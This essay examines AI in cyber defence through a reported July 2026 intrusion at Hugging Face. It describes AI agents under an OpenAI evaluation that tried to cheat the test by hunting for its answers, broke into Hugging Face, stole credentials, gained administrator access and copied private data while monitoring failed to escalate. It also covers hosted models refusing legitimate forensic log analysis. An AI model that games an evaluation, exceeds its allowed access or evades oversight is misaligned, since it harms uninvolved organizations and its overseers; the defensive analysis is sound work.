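Other vendors are also letting agents change systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* describes "green" agents in Microsoft's Project Perception that take corrective action, and compares them with Google's AI Threat Defense. Much of their work is to close weaknesses before an attack, when there is usually time to get human approval.

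Defender comes closer to an answer because people approve a type of action in advance and review each case afterwards. This combines speed with human control fairly well for workstations and ordinary accounts, provided the 99% figure holds on the customer's own network. It works less well for a payroll server, where a mistake may be too damaging to justify advance approval and waiting for someone to approve each action may take too long.

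One way around this is to have software take a more limited action. When an attacker compromises a critical system, Microsoft uses what it calls granular containment, which blocks particular connections while trying to keep the system running. If a payroll server can still pay salaries but can't open remote sessions on other machines, it is much less useful to an intruder. A company might let software impose that restriction overnight without human approval.

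## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test

The intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is an unusually good test of CrowdStrike's argument. AI agents carried out the intrusion without a person directing their steps, and Hugging Face was already using AI to sort its security alerts.

The agents ran on OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. In its August technical report, OpenAI says the agents looked for the test's solutions online and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Hugging Face had reached the same view in its technical report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which calls the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

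### The weekend of 11 July

The agents uploaded malicious datasets, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. This let the agents steal credentials and later run their own commands. They then spread to other servers and gained administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers that work together). Most of the times below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

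| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action, outside Hugging Face |
| Saturday 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| Saturday, by 19:53 | They fully control one server and are spreading to others |
| Saturday, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters |
| Monday 13 July | The security team cuts their network access |
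| Monday, 14:14 | Last recorded action |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor noze's summary of the technical report says when the first alert appeared or when a person first read it. Hugging Face wrote on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. If so, the agents were inside for most of the weekend and had administrator access for up to 39 and a half hours.

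They copied four private code repositories and read an internal database. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test and some records of searches.

### A warning that paged nobody

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with finding the attack. A language model triages the company's telemetry to separate real signals from noise, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. This is better evidence for AI triage than a benchmark score, because the system found a real intrusion in live data. But it is only one success, and Hugging Face doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises or how long the agents had been inside before it detected them.

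The warning then did not reach anyone quickly. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but didn't raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. According to noze, the separate signals were never combined while the attack was running. Hugging Face's disclosure fits Hatagale's account better.

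If the system had already recognized the attack, Hugging Face mainly needed a better paging rule; otherwise, it needed better analysis. The answer could differ between stages of the attack. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), writes on the SANS website that the agents' early probes were each too minor to trigger escalation.

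Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. That could have made a large difference in July, because even a fairly slow human response could have come in time. OpenAI says the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters. Someone who cut them off an hour after they gained that access on Saturday night could still have prevented most of the 5,022 actions recorded on Sunday and Monday, which included the download of a 731-megabyte private file.

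OpenAI had trouble with escalation too. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools flagged suspicious scanning inside its research systems. Staff traced the scanning to agents taking the same test, but the on-call responders advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. Jake Williams, an expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called a gap in OpenAI's monitoring "nothing short of negligence".

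OpenAI's responders knew about the activity in June but misjudged it, so a better paging rule wouldn't have solved the problem. An AI agent that collected more evidence might have helped them see how serious the activity was.

### Rebuilding the record

While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's team recovered some of the intruding agents' logs from an outside server those agents had used as a base. The team then had other AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. These agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

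The analysis also found secrets that a plain scan of the logs had missed. The intruders had encoded much of their data, so the scan recovered only about a quarter of the exposed secrets. The team found the rest after the AI model worked out the encoding. Finding them probably mattered more than the hours saved, because an intruder can keep using any stolen password that the victim doesn't know to change.

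"Hours instead of days" is Hugging Face's estimate, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. Hugging Face also had the attacker's logs, which few victims can expect to recover. Even with them, the AI couldn't settle every question. The agents had scattered code from the test across Hugging Face's systems, and it looked much like rootkits, malware that hides deep in a computer. Where the team couldn't be sure, it rebuilt the system from a clean copy. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that these rebuilds affected about a third of the company's infrastructure.

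Hugging Face writes that AI let it "match the adversary's speed". That may be true of the investigation, but the team was already fighting the intrusion when it recovered the logs that the investigation relied on, and the investigation couldn't make up for the time lost over the weekend.

### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models hosted by other companies. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

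The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running the model itself also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

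This advice is harder for most organizations to follow. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting models, and that it already had the hardware and engineers to set one up at short notice. A hospital might be able to rent the hardware, but it would also have to connect the model to its logs, alerts and accounts. Forrester notes that even Hugging Face had to make a high-stakes decision during an incident about which model to trust. Organizations that pay for managed detection could ask their provider which model it would use and whether it has tested that model on real malware.

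Defenders had other options before July if they had applied early enough. Anthropic runs a program that gives vetted security teams access to some uses its models normally block. OpenAI launched a similar program in February and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, in April. Also in April, Anthropic opened its more powerful Mythos-class models to about a dozen partners and more than 40 other organizations.

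Since the intrusion, SafeMind has given defenders another possible source of models, which CrowdStrike describes as built for defenders. Security chiefs have also changed their advice, with the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) telling organizations to check within a month that a model would analyze malicious code for them during a live response, and to test an open-weight model as a fallback.

One successful check isn't enough, because a hosted model can change without the customer knowing.

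### Did the defenders lack frontier AI?

In his September keynote, George Kurtz said most people had drawn the wrong lesson from the intrusion. According to CRN, he said that "the attackers had frontier AI, and the defenders didn't", and that Hugging Face was spared because of the agents' intent, not the defense. CrowdStrike had advised OpenAI on its investigation, so Kurtz may have known more than the public did, but he was also launching SafeMind as the answer.

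He is largely right about intent. The agents had enough access to do serious harm, but they sent every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services with a setting that only simulates the result. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Forlini, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A ransomware group with the same access on a Saturday night might have encrypted much of the company's data before Monday.

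Hugging Face's controls did, however, block 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and cluster keys, Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents gained permission to change source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in any software it released. These controls limited the damage but did not stop the intrusion, and the agents still read one record that contained 136 keys.

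Kurtz's claim about frontier AI is weaker. Hugging Face's existing AI had flagged the attack, and the delay came from the failure to page someone. A stronger model might have rated the alert as more serious, but a simple rule to page someone whenever the system found a likely compromise could also have prevented the delay. When hosted frontier models refused to help with the investigation, investigators used an open-weight model instead.

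OpenAI's experience also counts against him. OpenAI had some of the most capable models in the world, yet it took a week to realize that its own agents had broken into another company. It already offers customers a review model but wasn't using it to watch these tests. When OpenAI later tested that model, it found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sample.

### Ordinary weaknesses at unusual volume

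Others think the intrusion was mainly about familiar security failures. Because of a setup error, one credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters, and noze argues that such identity mistakes contributed more to the incident's severity than the software flaws did. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says AI's involvement doesn't change the fix, which is to give accounts fewer permissions, make credentials expire quickly and watch for machine accounts that behave strangely. Sophos, a security vendor, agrees that "fundamentals still decide the outcome".

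Hugging Face accepts much of this. In extracts that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company writes that a capable human could have found and exploited the same weaknesses. The agents differed in the number of actions they took. Most of the 17,600 achieved nothing, but together they tested enough possibilities to find a way through.

Agents can make old mistakes much more dangerous because they can make so many more attempts to find them. If each attempt independently has a one in 5,000 chance of finding a serious mistake, a person who makes 200 attempts has about a 4% chance of finding one, while agents that make 10,000 have about an 86% chance. Fixing mistakes is still worthwhile, since fixing nine-tenths of them would reduce the agents' chance to about 18%. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real attempts aren't independent.

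Avoidable mistakes let the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion spread so widely, but the agents also used previously unknown flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance is therefore right to warn that basic security hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents.

### CrowdStrike's case after the intrusion

The intrusion strongly supports CrowdStrike's practical advice. Narrow permissions and better control of credentials would have hindered the agents. Removing blind spots between systems would have hindered them too, because the evidence was spread across several systems. SafeMind might have found the misconfigured credential in advance if the customer's digital copy had reproduced it. The incident also supports the modest version of the machine-speed argument, in which AI triages and investigates while people decide what to do.

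The intrusion gives much less support to Kurtz's claim that defenders now have "no time at all". Rapid7, another security vendor, argues similarly that agents remove the pauses between stages that used to give defenders a chance to intervene. Yet the agents in this intrusion took hours to gain broad control. On their busiest day they took 7,677 recorded actions, about one every 11 seconds across all the agents. That is fast, but much of the difficulty for defenders came from the amount of evidence and the missing page.

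It is less clear whether software should have contained the intrusion without approval. Automatic containment is easiest to justify in a weekend attack that nobody notices, because otherwise there may be no response until Monday. But the agents had spread to eleven servers in a way that let them restore their access, so isolating one server wouldn't have removed them. Software that acts too readily also causes outages. Tech Trenches describes an experiment called OpenSec, in which GPT-5.2 took containment action in every simulated incident, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%.

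Lee suggests the simpler measure of planting fake credentials and systems that no employee has a reason to use. Agents can't easily tell them from real ones, so an attempt to use one is a strong sign of an intrusion. Letting software respond to that signal without approval would be much less risky than letting it act on a model's judgment of ambiguous logs.

### How far one incident can be generalized

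OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals, switched off its production safeguards and given some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. Hugging Face was also an unusual target because its business involves processing files that strangers upload. Dubach rightly says that one unusual test can't show how often agents will attack real companies.

It does show that they can, and there are other cases. According to Fortune (2026), the security company Sysdig reported fully autonomous ransomware in the same month, which it called Jadepuffer. Criminals' agents may be less capable than OpenAI's research model, but criminals are also less likely to stop at copying test answers.

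Hugging Face's defenders may have been less typical than its attackers. The company had AI triage, spare computing power and staff who knew how to run their own models. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the incident and found three in which a model had reached the internet and compromised real organizations, two of which hadn't noticed.
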